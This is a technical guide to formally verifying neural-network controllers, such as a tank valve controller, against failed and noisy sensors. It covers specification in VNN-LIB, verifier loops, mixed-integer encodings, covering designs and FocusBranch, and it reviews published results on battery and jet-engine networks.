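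Pal and colleagues set the size of an error as a percentage of the actual value. This is reasonable for noise that grows with the signal, but it allows no error in a reading of 0. Every nominal reading of B is 0, so any percentage would leave only the nominal reading to check. An absolute error, or a percentage of the sensor's range, avoids this problem.

SFAI also lets the error differ at each time step, so it includes many histories that a biased or stuck sensor can't produce. For example, a controller might add 0.15 times the difference between a sensor's newest and oldest readings to its nominal opening of 0.8. If each reading can be off by up to 1 independently of the other, the opening can change by 0.3 and the check fails. A constant bias cancels out of the difference, so it doesn't affect the opening.

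A more exact set represents a bias as one unknown value added to all five readings. Pal and colleagues use star sets, which can represent this. A star set is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, with linear limits on the coefficients. Their noise model has a separate coefficient for each time step, but for a bias the engineer would use one coefficient and a vector with a 1 in each of the sensor's five places. For a steady drift, those entries would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

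A sensor can also fail partway through the window, for example by giving three good readings and then two bad ones. A full-range interval at every time step already includes this case. If the failed value is fixed at −1, each possible starting point of the failure needs its own box, so each sensor needs five boxes.

### Give the healthy sensors their normal noise

The remaining sensors keep their ordinary errors, and each can have its own tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ from its calibration data. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the list of groups that may fail and $V_i$ the values that sensor $i$ may report when it fails. For a network with one input per sensor, the whole perturbation set is

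$$X = \bigcup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \{x : x_i \in V_i \text{ for } i \in F, \ \ |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for } i \notin F\}.$$

Each group contributes one box if its $V_i$ are intervals or single values.

Rounding is another reason to allow healthy sensors a small noise interval instead of treating their readings as exact. A computer can't store a reading such as 0.7 exactly. A 32-bit number holds about 0.69999999, which falls just outside a specification that requires exactly 0.7. In the 2026 annual verification contest, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if its input met the specification with no tolerance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

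Giving each sensor a separate interval can admit readings that no working system could produce, because many quantities on an aircraft or in a plant rise and fall together. This hardly matters at a single nominal reading, where healthy sensors differ from their nominal values only by noise, but it matters more when the specification covers a range of plant states. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both measure the coolant flow to within 0.05, and the specification covers every flow from −0.5 to 0.5. Two working sensors can then disagree by at most 0.1, but separate intervals would allow one to read 0.5 while the other reads −0.5. The verifier could return that pair as a counterexample even though it cannot occur when both sensors work.

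Repairing the specification by requiring $|x_1 - x_2| \le 0.1$ would exclude the disagreements that a broken sensor produces. For example, if the flow is 0.5 and sensor 1 drops to −1, the constraint removes that reading from the set. It keeps the failed sensor within 0.15 of the true flow, so the specification no longer contains a hard failure.

Correlation constraints should therefore apply only to the healthy sensors. For example, the piece of the set in which sensor 1 has failed should have no constraint involving sensor 1, but the piece in which sensor 7 has failed can keep the limit on sensors 1 and 2.

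A wrong constraint can make a proof invalid, because working sensors don't always agree as expected. If the pipe leaks between the two flow meters, both may be right while their readings differ by far more than 0.1, and the controller's action matters a great deal during a leak. Omitting a constraint never makes a proof invalid, since the proof then covers more readings than necessary. It therefore makes sense to start with plain boxes and add a constraint only after the verifier returns a counterexample that healthy sensors could not produce.

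### State what the controller must still do

The output property depends on what the plant needs after a failure. If the controller chooses between a few modes, the engineer can require the same mode as at the nominal reading. For a continuous action, a bounded change is more natural. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, combines a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ in one number, which for a single output is

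$$g(x) = \max\bigl(f(x) - u,\ \ l - f(x)\bigr).$$

The property holds if $g$ is at most zero everywhere in the perturbation set. With one failed sensor and noise of 0.05 on the others, B's opening can fall to 0.614 or rise to 0.986, so the largest value of $g$ is −0.014 and B passes.

Requiring the normal action from a controller with a broken sensor is sometimes too strict, and a safe fallback is enough. For the hot tank, opening the valve too far may waste coolant without endangering anything. The engineer could then drop the upper limit and require only $f(x) \ge 0.6$. If separate software detects dead sensors and moves the valve to a fixed position, the network has to handle only the failures that the software misses.

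Which outputs are acceptable also depends on who or what uses them. In a 2023 project, EASA, the European aviation regulator, and Collins Aerospace used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings. Maintenance staff use those estimates on the ground and may have time to question a strange one, whereas a valve controller's output moves the valve immediately. Pal and colleagues offer two scores. The first counts the time steps at which the whole range of possible outputs stays within its limits, and the second gives partial credit when only part of that range does. They recommend the first for applications that call for caution. A valve controller needs it because a range that is only partly within the limits may include an unsafe opening.

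The limit on change can also apply around every healthy reading instead of one nominal reading. This requires comparing two runs of the same network, one with healthy readings and one with a failed sensor. B would fail this version with a limit of 0.2, because a healthy reading may be −1 and the failed one 1, so the opening can change by $2 \times 0.12 = 0.24$.

Some combinations of properties are impossible for any controller that acts only on the current readings. Suppose a hot tank needs the valve open, a cold one needs it shut, and the two states differ only in sensors 1 and 2. If sensor 1 fails in the hot tank and reports its cold value, the controller receives the same twelve readings as when sensor 2 fails in the cold tank and reports its hot value. The controller must then give the same output in both cases, which is wrong for one of them. If any $k$ sensors may report anything in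 their range, two states that need incompatible actions must differ in more than $2k$ sensors. Checking this before training can save an engineer from trying to train a network to meet an impossible specification.

### A specification for controller B

The check that follows allows one hard failure in any of B's twelve sensors, with noise of up to 0.05 on the other eleven. The perturbation set is a union of twelve boxes:

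$$X = \bigcup_{i=1}^{12} \{x : -1 \le x_i \le 1, \ \ |x_j| \le 0.05 \text{ for every } j \ne i\}.$$

The set of acceptable outputs is $Y = [0.6,\, 1.0]$.

VNN-LIB is the standard text format for such checks. Roy and colleagues published the foundations of its second version in 2026. A file begins with a version line, followed by a declaration of the network's inputs and outputs and then a list of assertions. The network itself stays in a separate file. The main part of the specification for B looks like this, with dots in place of repeated lines:

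```
(declare-network B
  (declare-input  X real [1,12])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (or
  ; sensor 1 has failed
  (and (>= X[0,0]  -1.0)   (<= X[0,0]  1.0)
       (>= X[0,1]  -0.05)  (<= X[0,1]  0.05)
       ...
       (>= X[0,11] -0.05)  (<= X[0,11] 0.05))
  ; sensor 2 has failed
  (and (>= X[0,0]  -0.05)  (<= X[0,0]  0.05)
       (>= X[0,1]  -1.0)   (<= X[0,1]  1.0)
       ...
       (>= X[0,11] -0.05)  (<= X[0,11] 0.05))
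  ...))

; the valve is too far shut or too far open
(assert (or (< Y[0,0] 0.6) (> Y[0,0] 1.0)))
```

Indices start at zero, so `X[0,0]` is sensor 1 and `X[0,11]` is sensor 12. Each box needs 24 bounds, so covering every possible single failure takes 288 bounds, and covering every possible pair takes 1,584. Generating them with a short script is safer than typing them by hand.

The type `real` lets the verifier assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues introduced it because many tools already make this assumption, although the deployed network rounds its results. An engineer who uses `real` accepts that, because of rounding, the proof might not hold for the deployed network.

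The last assertion describes an unacceptable opening because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier returns "sat" if it finds an input that satisfies all the assertions, and "unsat" if it proves that none exists, which means the property holds. If an engineer writes the desired range in the last assertion instead, the verifier searches for an input that produces an acceptable opening. The nominal reading is such an input, so the verifier returns "sat", which looks like a violation.

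A more dangerous mistake is to put the two output limits in separate assertions. All assertions must hold together, and no opening is both below 0.6 and above 1.0, so the verifier would return "unsat" for any controller. Swapped bounds have a similar effect, because the input box is empty when a sensor's lower limit is above its upper limit.

Two quick tests can catch these errors. The first is to delete the output assertion and run each box separately, and every run should return "sat". The second is to tighten the output limits until the controller should fail. With one failure and normal noise, B's opening can change by 0.186, so a limit of 0.18 must produce a counterexample.

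Tool support still varies. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 contest's regular track came in both versions of the format, and that tools fell back to version 1.0 when they didn't recognise something in 2.0. The contest's rules allow the input region to be a union of boxes. One entrant, Agate, could not read strict inequalities at the time. Using `<=` and `>=` in the last assertion avoids this problem and makes the check only slightly stricter, since an opening of exactly 0.6 would then count as a violation.

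Correlation constraints need more than boxes. To limit the difference between sensors 1 and 2, the engineer adds two lines inside each `and` block where both sensors are healthy:

```
(<= (- X[0,0] X[0,1]) 0.1)
(<= (- X[0,1] X[0,0]) 0.1)
```

Version 2.0 permits such arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 could not express linear constraints, while Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic as unchanged between versions, so it is worth trying a small example on the chosen tool first. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the contest, reported extending it to handle relations between inputs.

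The second version can also express the comparison of two runs. The file declares the network twice and marks the second copy as `equal-to` the first. One copy receives the healthy readings and the other the corrupted ones, and an assertion compares their outputs.

### What CERN's engineers specified

Published specifications for industrial controllers are a useful guide to what engineers think of checking. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues examined a network for a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network was a preliminary version that CERN did not intend to deploy. It takes three temperatures as inputs and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. It chooses one of three operating modes (ventilation, showering or bypass) and sets the fan speed.

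They wrote six properties:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the network select each mode? | They found readings that do |
| Can the fan speed reach each of four ranges? | They found readings that do |
| In ventilation mode, does the fan stay between 60% and 100%? | Violated |
| If all temperatures rise, does ventilation mode continue? | Violated |
| Do the mode outputs stay free of numerical overflow? | No counterexample |
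| Does the mode stay the same after a slight change in the readings? | Violated |

A counterexample is the result the engineer wants in the first two rows. Fink and colleagues show how to write the fan-speed question as a verification problem. The engineer claims that the speed never enters a given range, and a reading that disproves the claim shows that the network can reach that range.

Checking the fan-speed rule in the third row revealed a real fault. When the team fed the temperatures that violated it into a simulator of the industrial computer, the fan speed was wrong there too. But the formal version of this rule in their paper lacks the "not" that the other five have, so read literally, it requires the fan to break the rule. This may be a misprint, but it shows how easy it is to reverse a property by mistake.

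The printed assertion for the robustness property also differs from its description. The description refers to a slight change in the readings, but the assertion compares the modes in two consecutive cycles without limiting how much the temperatures may change between them. Any such limit would have to be elsewhere in the code.

None of the six properties concerns a failed sensor. A new property could require that, from a nominal reading in ventilation mode, the network stays in that mode and keeps the fan between 60% and 100% when any one thermometer reports any value it can produce. The choice of range would matter here too. The team's example code limits the verifier to values from 20.0 to 25.0 for the first temperature, which suits a working thermometer but leaves out a failed one that reports 0.

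The new property would be easy to test within the team's limits. They rounded temperatures to one decimal place, which left 51, 41 and 131 possible values for the three inputs, and ran all 273,921 combinations in 288 seconds. Around one nominal reading, if one sensor fails and the other two are exact, there are 221 distinct combinations. Including the values that a dead or disconnected thermometer reports would add only a few more.

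## Running the check when any few sensors may fail

How to run the check depends mostly on how many groups of sensors could fail together. If any $k$ of $n$ sensors may fail, the number of groups of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

Twelve sensors form 66 pairs. A lidar that measures distances with 61 laser beams has 35,990 triples of beams, and a 784-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. At one second per group, a verifier would take about a minute to check the pairs, ten hours to check the triples and about 76,000 years to check the sets of five.

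Most controllers with a dozen sensors therefore need only an ordinary verifier run in a loop. The more elaborate methods help when the loop would take too long.

### One box query for each group

As in the specification for controller B, each query checks one box of inputs, in which one group of sensors can take any value in its full range and the others vary only within their normal noise. The property holds if the verifier proves it for every box, and a counterexample in any box disproves it.

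For the tank, the number of queries never exceeds 924, the count for groups of six.

Li and colleagues describe a Python interface to alpha-beta-CROWN that suits this loop. The sketch below adapts it to the tank:

```
from itertools import combinations
from abcrown import (ABCrownSolver, ConfigBuilder,
                     IOConstraints, input_vars, output_vars)

x, y = input_vars(12), output_vars(1)
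cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/timeout", 30)
solver = ABCrownSolver(margin, x, y, config=cfg)

k = 1
for failed in combinations(range(12), k):
    low  = [-1.0 if i in failed else -0.05 for i in range(12)]
    high = [ 1.0 if i in failed else  0.05 for i in range(12)]
    query = IOConstraints(
        input_vars=x, output_vars=y,
        input_constraints=(x >= low) & (x <= high),
        output_constraints=(y[0] < 0.0))
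    print(failed, solver.verify(constraints=query).status)
```

The model `margin` computes $\max(f(x) - 1.0,\ 0.6 - f(x))$, which is negative when the valve opening is strictly within its limits. For controller B, every query should return "verified" when `k` is 1 and "falsified" when `k` is 2. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, the 66 pairs take at most about 33 minutes.

The output constraint in this interface is the condition that must hold, whereas a VNN-LIB file describes a violation, so copying the condition between them without negating it checks the wrong property.

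If the bounds for a query are too loose, the verifier splits the box. Splitting works well here because only the failed sensors have wide intervals. Cutting each wide interval into ten pieces gives 10 boxes for one failed sensor, 100 for two, and a trillion if all twelve sensors have their full range.

### One query with a binary variable for each sensor

For 61 rays and three failures, an engineer may prefer one large query to 35,990 small ones. The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network already has a variable for each neuron that may be on or off. The engineer adds a variable $z_i$ for each sensor, equal to 1 if that sensor has failed and 0 if it is healthy. The readings then satisfy

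$$(x_{0,i} - \varepsilon_i)(1 - z_i) + a_i z_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; (x_{0,i} + \varepsilon_i)(1 - z_i) + b_i z_i,$$

$$z_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \le k.$$

The reading stays within $\varepsilon_i$ of its nominal value when $z_i = 0$ and can lie anywhere from $a_i$ to $b_i$ when $z_i = 1$. For the tank, with noise of 0.05, the limits on each reading are $\pm(0.05 + 0.95 z_i)$.

The optimiser then searches for the smallest valve opening, choosing the failed sensors and all the readings together. A second run finds the largest opening. If either is outside the limits, the values of $z_i$ identify the sensors responsible.

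These variables can also describe more complicated failures:

- If one sensor supplies several network inputs, all of those inputs use the same $z_i$.
- If a dead sensor always reads −1, setting $a_i = b_i = -1$ describes it. The limit on the sum also allows fewer than $k$ failures, so the engineer doesn't have to add those cases separately.
- For shared power supplies, let $s_i = 1$ mean that sensor $i$ fails by itself and $p_g = 1$ mean that supply $g$ fails. The constraint $z_i \le s_i + p_g$ lets a sensor fail only if it or its supply has failed. Limiting the sum of all $s_i$ and $p_g$ to 1 allows one such event.

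The engineer can also ask for the fewest failures that break the property. The optimiser then minimises $\sum z_i$ while requiring an opening of, say, at most 0.59 or at least 1.01. If the healthy sensors have no error, the minimum is one failure for controller A and two for controller B.

A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting the binary variables take fractional values. If the healthy sensors are exact, the readings this allows form the convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derived, so no convex approximation of the input set can be tighter. The solver still needs good bounds on each neuron, and bounds computed over the full-range box are valid but often much too loose.

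Deng and colleagues tested a pure mixed-integer encoding on image classifiers with three to six changed pixels. On fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, it verified 1,245 of 1,817 candidate cases, in an average of 59 seconds. Those networks had 784 input pixels and 384 to 1,536 neurons. The encoding verified none of the convolutional networks, which had at least 3,604 neurons, each connected to a small patch of the image. A controller with 61 inputs and a few hundred neurons is smaller than most of the networks on which the encoding worked. That is encouraging, but the study did not test the encoding on a controller.

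### Adding the k largest contributions

Bound propagation can handle the whole k-of-n set without listing every group of $k$ sensors. It applies the earlier rule for linear controllers to each neuron, adding the $k$ largest contributions instead of all $n$.

For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.6, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on four sensors and a total of 0.75 at the nominal reading. Each sensor reads 0 when healthy and anything from −1 to 1 when it fails.

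| Sensors that may fail | Largest change | Range of the neuron's total |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.15 to 1.35 |
| Any two | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | −0.25 to 1.75 |
| All four | 1.4 | −0.65 to 2.15 |

If one sensor fails, the total stays positive, so the neuron is always on and the verifier can treat it as linear. If two fail, the neuron may switch off, so the verifier has to approximate it.

This bound is exact for a single linear function. The trouble starts when the verifier combines several neurons, because each bound can assume a different failed sensor. A controller with two sensors shows the effect:

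$$f(x) = 0.8 - 0.15\max(0,\; x_1 + 0.2x_2) - 0.15\max(0,\; 0.2x_1 + x_2).$$

If one sensor fails and the other reads 0, one neuron's output is at most 1 and the other's is at most 0.2. The opening then falls by at most $0.15 \times 1.2 = 0.18$, to 0.62, which is safe. But bounding each neuron separately gives 1 for both, because the first neuron's worst case is a failure of sensor 1 and the second's is a failure of sensor 2. Combining these bounds gives a fall of $0.15 \times 2 = 0.30$, which would require both sensors to fail.

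Keeping the bounds as linear functions helps a little. When a neuron's total $t$ lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most $(t+1)/2$. The two neurons' outputs therefore sum to at most $1 + 0.6(x_1 + x_2)$, or 1.6 with one failure. The opening could then fall by 0.24, to 0.56, so the proof still fails. Two box queries succeed even with plain interval arithmetic, because each query assumes a particular sensor has failed.

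With hundreds of inputs, this looseness can be severe. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested their version, called top-t, on eight image classifiers, with one pixel changed in each image. An exact tool had already shown how many images were robust.

| Images | Network | Robust images | Proved by top-t alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits | Four convolutional networks | 95, 93, 94, 94 | 36, 57, 43, 0 |
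| Clothing | Two convolutional networks | 75, 83 | 0, 0 |
| Colour photographs | One convolutional network | 61 | 0 |

The method is much more useful on small parts of a problem, where fewer sensors are candidates for the worst failures. It can also supply the neuron bounds that a mixed-integer solver needs.

Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, the widely used bound-propagation library inside alpha-beta-CROWN, reported "verified" on some images for which they knew counterexamples. Its code for L0 balls treats every input as lying between 0 and 1, whatever limits the user gives. For a tank sensor that reads 0 when healthy, that code would cover a rise to 1 but miss a drop to −1. The mathematics of the method is sound, and ordinary box queries don't use this code. An engineer who needs the L0 option could rescale the sensor readings to run from 0 to 1 and add a layer in front of the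 network that converts them back to the original scale.

### Proving larger groups to save queries

A proof that the controller tolerates the simultaneous failure of six specific sensors also covers all 15 pairs among those six. A covering design is a collection of larger groups, called blocks, chosen so that every group of $k$ sensors lies inside at least one block.

Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with the Fano plane, which covers all 21 pairs of seven points with seven blocks. With the points named A to G, the blocks are

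$$ABC,\ ADF,\ AEG,\ BDG,\ BEF,\ CDE,\ CFG.$$

With seven sensors, seven box queries could therefore replace 21.

A covering for the tank is easy to build by hand. Dividing the twelve sensors into four groups of three and combining each pair of groups into a block gives six blocks of six sensors. Any two sensors belong to at most two groups, so some block contains both. If the controller passes all six queries, one per block, they replace the 66 queries for individual pairs of sensors.

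A block may fail the check even when the controller tolerates any two failures, because each block allows six failures instead of two. Suppose a linear controller has a weight of 0.04 on every sensor and a limit of 0.2 on the change in opening. Two failures change the opening by 0.08, but six change it by 0.24, so all six blocks fail. The engineer can then divide each block into three pairs of sensors and combine every two pairs, which gives three smaller blocks of four. Four failures change the opening by 0.16, so the smaller blocks pass. The check takes $6 + 18 = 24$ queries, far fewer than the 66 needed to check every pair of sensors separately.

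The same construction reduces the number of queries for the lidar. Its 61 rays can be split into eleven groups of five and one group of six. Any three rays belong to at most three groups, so 220 queries, one for each choice of three groups, cover all 35,990 triples of rays. Each query lets all 15 or 16 rays in the chosen groups fail.

Calzone, a 2023 tool for image classifiers by Shapira and colleagues, automates this process. It first samples 400 sets of pixels of each size up to 99 and measures how often and how quickly a fast box verifier proves them robust. It uses these results to pick the block sizes that should take the least total time. It then checks each block and divides those that fail. Once a failing block contains only $k$ pixels, an exact mixed-integer solver decides it. Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change.

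Shapira and colleagues built CoVerD to reduce the number of blocks. Very efficient coverings exist, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 pixels is not one of them. CoVerD starts with a covering of more points than the image has and deletes the surplus from every block. For example, deleting points E, F and G from the Fano plane leaves

$$ABC,\ AD,\ BD,\ CD$$

and three blocks with one point each, which contain no pairs and need no check. The remaining four blocks cover all six pairs of four points. Their sizes differ, so CoVerD estimates how many blocks of each size a covering will have before choosing one. On average it proved robustness 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. It also verified some cases with six pixels within 42 minutes.

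CoVerD's box queries let every pixel in a block change, although only $k$ can. In their 2026 AAAI paper on the convex hull of L0 balls, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced these queries with the top-t bound, so that at most $k$ pixels in each block change. CoVerD could then verify larger blocks, so it needed fewer of them. On its hardest benchmarks it ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower on cases that both versions finished within minutes.

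### FocusBranch

The methods so far either specify which sensors may fail or leave the choice open within a block. Deng and colleagues' tool, FocusBranch, can also require some failures to occur in one part of the input while the rest may occur anywhere.

It does this with nodes, each of which has a focus set $S$ and a level $l$ and allows at most $k - l$ failures outside $S$. If any two of the tank's twelve sensors may fail, then $k = 2$, and the node with $S = \{1\}$ and $l = 1$ allows sensor 1 and at most one other sensor to fail. A proof for this node covers all eleven pairs that include sensor 1, as well as every case where only one sensor fails.

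The bound for a node adds the $l$ largest contributions inside $S$ to the $k-l$ largest of all those that remain. For the four-sensor neuron above with two failures, the ordinary bound on the change was 1.0. For the node with $S = \{3\}$ and $l = 1$, sensor 3 contributes 0.1 and sensor 1 contributes 0.6, so the bound is 0.7. The neuron's total stays at or above 0.05, so the neuron is always on.

When FocusBranch can't prove a node, it divides the node in one of two ways. If the focus set has exactly $l$ sensors, FocusBranch creates a new node for each further sensor and raises the level by one, which Deng and colleagues call concrete branching. If the focus set has more than $l$ sensors, FocusBranch replaces it with smaller blocks from a covering design and keeps the level the same, which they call super branching. For example, a node at level 2 with focus set $\{1,3,7,8\}$ can become three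 nodes, with focus sets $\{1,3,7\}$, $\{1,3,8\}$ and $\{3,7,8\}$. Every pair of sensors from the original focus set is in at least one of the new sets.

Concrete branching can save many checks when the bounds are too loose for only a few sensors. Suppose the bound for all pairs of the tank's sensors is too loose. FocusBranch creates twelve nodes, one for each sensor, and proves those for sensors 3 to 12. Those ten proofs cover every pair except $\{1,2\}$, so it needs only one more node. The check takes $1 + 12 + 1 = 14$ bounds instead of 66 box queries. If the bound for the last pair is also too loose, a mixed-integer solver decides that pair exactly.

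A planner samples nodes at different starting levels, measures how often the bound proves them and how long each takes, and picks the one with the shortest predicted total time. Starting at level 0 means trying the whole k-of-n set at once, and starting at level $k$ is equivalent to CoVerD with the top-t bound.

Deng and colleagues compared the tools on eleven classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, with a limit of half an hour per image. They first searched for counterexamples and removed the images with known ones, which left 740 cases for five changed pixels.

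| Network type | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |
| Total | 740 | 641 | 375 | 100 |

With six pixels, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646 cases.

Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from checking many nodes at once on a graphics processor. Deng and colleagues repeated the tests with five and six pixels without parallel processing, and added the two hardest networks with three pixels. FocusBranch still led CoVerD with top-t by 292 to 197 on fully connected networks, but fell behind by 140 to 155 on convolutional networks. Chance also played some part, since in a repeat on one network FocusBranch went from 15 verified cases to 18 while the competing method went from 18 to 12, which reversed their order.

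FocusBranch's lead on fully connected networks is the more relevant result for a controller that reads a list of sensor values. However, five of the six fully connected networks were trained to withstand few-pixel changes, which makes them easier to verify. On the sixth, FocusBranch verified 47 of 68 five-pixel cases, while CoVerD with top-t verified 9.

### What carries over to controllers

All these test results come from image classifiers. None of them measures how fast the tools would verify a controller or how often they would succeed.

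The output is the easiest part to adapt. To show that a classifier keeps its answer, the tools prove that the correct label's score minus each other score is positive. For the valve, they would instead need to prove that $f(x) - 0.6$ and $1.0 - f(x)$ are never negative. The same bounds apply to these expressions, but an engineer would have to change the code that builds the output property.

The check also works when each sensor supplies several inputs. Both FocusBranch and the top-t method add up the contributions of a colour pixel's three numbers before choosing the $k$ largest. A sensor's five past readings can be grouped in the same way, but larger groups loosen the bounds. Deng and colleagues tested only three changed pixels on colour photographs, because this already changes nine inputs. FocusBranch verified four of the five colour cases and relied heavily on the mixed-integer solver.

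The addition works only if each input belongs to one sensor, so the engineer should move any calculation that combines readings from two sensors, such as a pressure difference, into an extra layer in front of the network.

If the healthy sensors are noisy, the bounds must change, because the image tools hold every unchanged pixel at its original value. The earlier formula for failures combined with noise gives the new bound. For the four-sensor neuron with one failure and noise of 0.05, the largest change is $0.05 \times 1.4 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.64$, so the total is at least 0.11 and the neuron stays on. A covering design works without new theory, since each box query can let the sensors outside the block vary within their normal noise.

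Large blocks may be less useful for controllers, though. CoVerD uses blocks of up to 200 pixels, about a quarter of a 784-pixel image, and neighbouring pixels often carry similar information. In the tank, a block of six sensors removes half of the controller's inputs.

### Acting on the answer

Before trusting one of these tools, an engineer should test it on controllers for which the correct result is known. When any one sensor may fail, the tool must report that controller A fails the check and controller B passes. The test should also include a controller that violates the property only when a sensor reading drops, because a tool with the input-range flaw described above might miss that violation.

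If one group returns "unknown", the check is unfinished, but the other proofs remain valid. The engineer can allow more time, split the failed sensors' ranges or give that group to a mixed-integer solver. Deng and colleagues found that Gurobi, a commercial solver, was on average ten times faster than alpha-beta-CROWN for this last step on their smallest network. If the group still can't be decided, the record should list it as unproved, for example "64 pairs verified, 2 unknown".

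Before counting a counterexample as a controller failure, the engineer runs the deployed network on it to confirm that the action is outside its limits, then checks that no more than $k$ sensors are wrong. A covering block can produce a counterexample with six wrong sensors when the specification allows only two. The engineer then repeats the check with smaller blocks, because this counterexample doesn't show that the controller fails the specification.

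It is also worth finding the other groups that break the property. In the mixed-integer encoding, the engineer can exclude a group $F$ that has already failed by adding

$$\sum_{i \in F} z_i \le |F| - 1$$

and running the optimiser again. This also excludes larger groups that contain $F$. Repeating the search until it finds nothing more gives a list of the smaller failures to fix, provided the first runs minimise the number of failed sensors. After retraining, the whole check has to start again, because the old proofs apply only to the old weights.

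Searching for counterexamples before a long proof can save time. With two failed sensors, the engineer can set each to the top or bottom of its range and run the network on all $66 \times 4 = 264$ combinations almost instantly. This search also helps with FocusBranch, which works through its nodes level by level and may reach a bad group late.

| Sensors and failures | Groups of size $k$ | Method to start with | After "unknown" | After a counterexample |
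|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with a short list of groups that fail together | As listed | One box query per group | Split the failed ranges, then use the mixed-integer encoding | Confirm on the deployed network, then fix and recheck |
| 12 sensors, any $k$ | At most 924 | One box query per group | As above | As above |
| 61 sensors, $k$ = 1 or 2 | 61 or 1,830 | One box query per group | As above | As above |
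| 61 sensors, $k$ = 3 | 35,990 | Mixed-integer encoding, or 220 covering blocks | Tighten the neuron bounds, or divide the block | If more than three sensors are wrong, divide the block; otherwise confirm and fix |
| 784 inputs, $k$ = 1 or 2 | 784 or 306,936 | Box queries in batches on a graphics processor | Use the mixed-integer encoding on that group | Confirm and fix |
| 784 inputs, $k$ = 3 to 6 | 80 million to 320 trillion | FocusBranch, adapted to the controller's output and noise | Allow more time, or prove a smaller $k$ | Confirm and fix |

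## What studies found under each kind of perturbation

Few researchers have tried both kinds of error on the same network. Pal and colleagues came closest in 2023. They added noise to one input or to all of them, at one time step or at every time step, and tried to prove that the output stayed within limits. Their two networks estimate the condition of a battery and of a jet engine, so neither is a controller.

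### Noise in one battery input or in all five

The battery network estimates the remaining charge from five inputs: voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. It receives 30 successive values of each, or 150 numbers. Pal and colleagues took 100 consecutive time steps from a test at −10 °C and required the estimate to stay within 5% of the true charge. They tried noise of 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the mean.

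With noise on one input, Pal and colleagues proved the property at all 100 time steps, at every noise level. With noise on all five inputs, they proved it at all 100 steps when the noise was 1% and at none when it was 2.5%. Both results held whether the noise affected one of the 30 values or all of them. They suggest that the latest value has by far the most influence on the estimate.

Because the star-set method is sound but incomplete, the scores of 100% are backed by proofs, while a score of 0% means only that the method found no proofs.

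With noise on all five inputs, their partial-credit score, the average share of the computed output range that lay inside the limits, was 73.87% at 2.5% noise and 35.95% at 5%. Doubling the noise roughly halved the score, as it would if the range already covered everything the limits allow and widened in proportion to the noise. If so, at 2.5% noise the range was about 1.35 times as wide as the limits allow, and the proofs would start to fail at around 1.8% noise.

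This network tolerates at least 10% noise in one input, but when all five are noisy, the proofs stop succeeding somewhere between 1% and 2.5%. The study's contribution is the size of this gap, since the single-input result could not have been worse at equal noise levels, because the all-input set contains the single-input set.

Noise on one input at every time step changes 30 values, while noise on every input at one time step changes five. Neither set contains the other, so either could have been harder to verify. The battery network passed with 10% noise on the 30 values, but verification produced no proof with 2.5% noise on the five. In this case, the number of noisy sensors mattered much more than the number of noisy values.

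When perturbing a single input, Pal and colleagues tested only the third, and their figures suggest that the result may not hold for every other input. The proof at 10% noise means that the third input uses at most 0.10 of the permitted output range per percent of noise, while all five inputs together use about 0.54. If the effects add up, the other four account for at least 0.44, or 0.11 each on average, so at least one of them would exceed the limits at 10% noise. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it is a good reason not to read the result as "any one input may be off by 10%".

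The largest noise in the study, 10%, was also small compared with a hard failure, since a dead sensor that reports zero is off by 100% of the true value.

### The jet-engine network

The jet-engine network predicts remaining life from 17 inputs over 30 time steps, or 510 numbers. Pal and colleagues tested it on one engine from a simulated dataset and allowed the prediction to be off by up to 10 in either direction. The table gives the percentage of 100 time steps at which they proved that the prediction stayed within this limit.

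| Noise | One sensor, one time step | One sensor, all 30 time steps | All inputs, one time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 13% |

The low scores are mostly due to the network's poor accuracy. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't follow the true remaining life well, so most of its predictions were probably outside the limits even without noise. An engineer can check for this by running the network on the nominal reading first. If the property fails there, it fails for every perturbation set that includes that reading.

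Among the few time steps that could pass, noise on one sensor throughout prevented more proofs than noise on all 17 inputs at one step. The battery network showed the opposite. The difference is only five time steps, but it suggests that the number of faulty sensors is a poor predictor of harm unless the engineer also knows how long the fault lasts and how the network uses past readings.

The paper is inconsistent on some details. The engine noise levels are 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% in the text but 1%, 2.5% and 5% in the table, so it is unclear which levels the scores are for. For the battery, according to the text, noise on one input at every time step took "almost three times longer" to check than noise at a single step, but the times in the table are about 21 seconds and 0.7 seconds, a difference of about 30 times.

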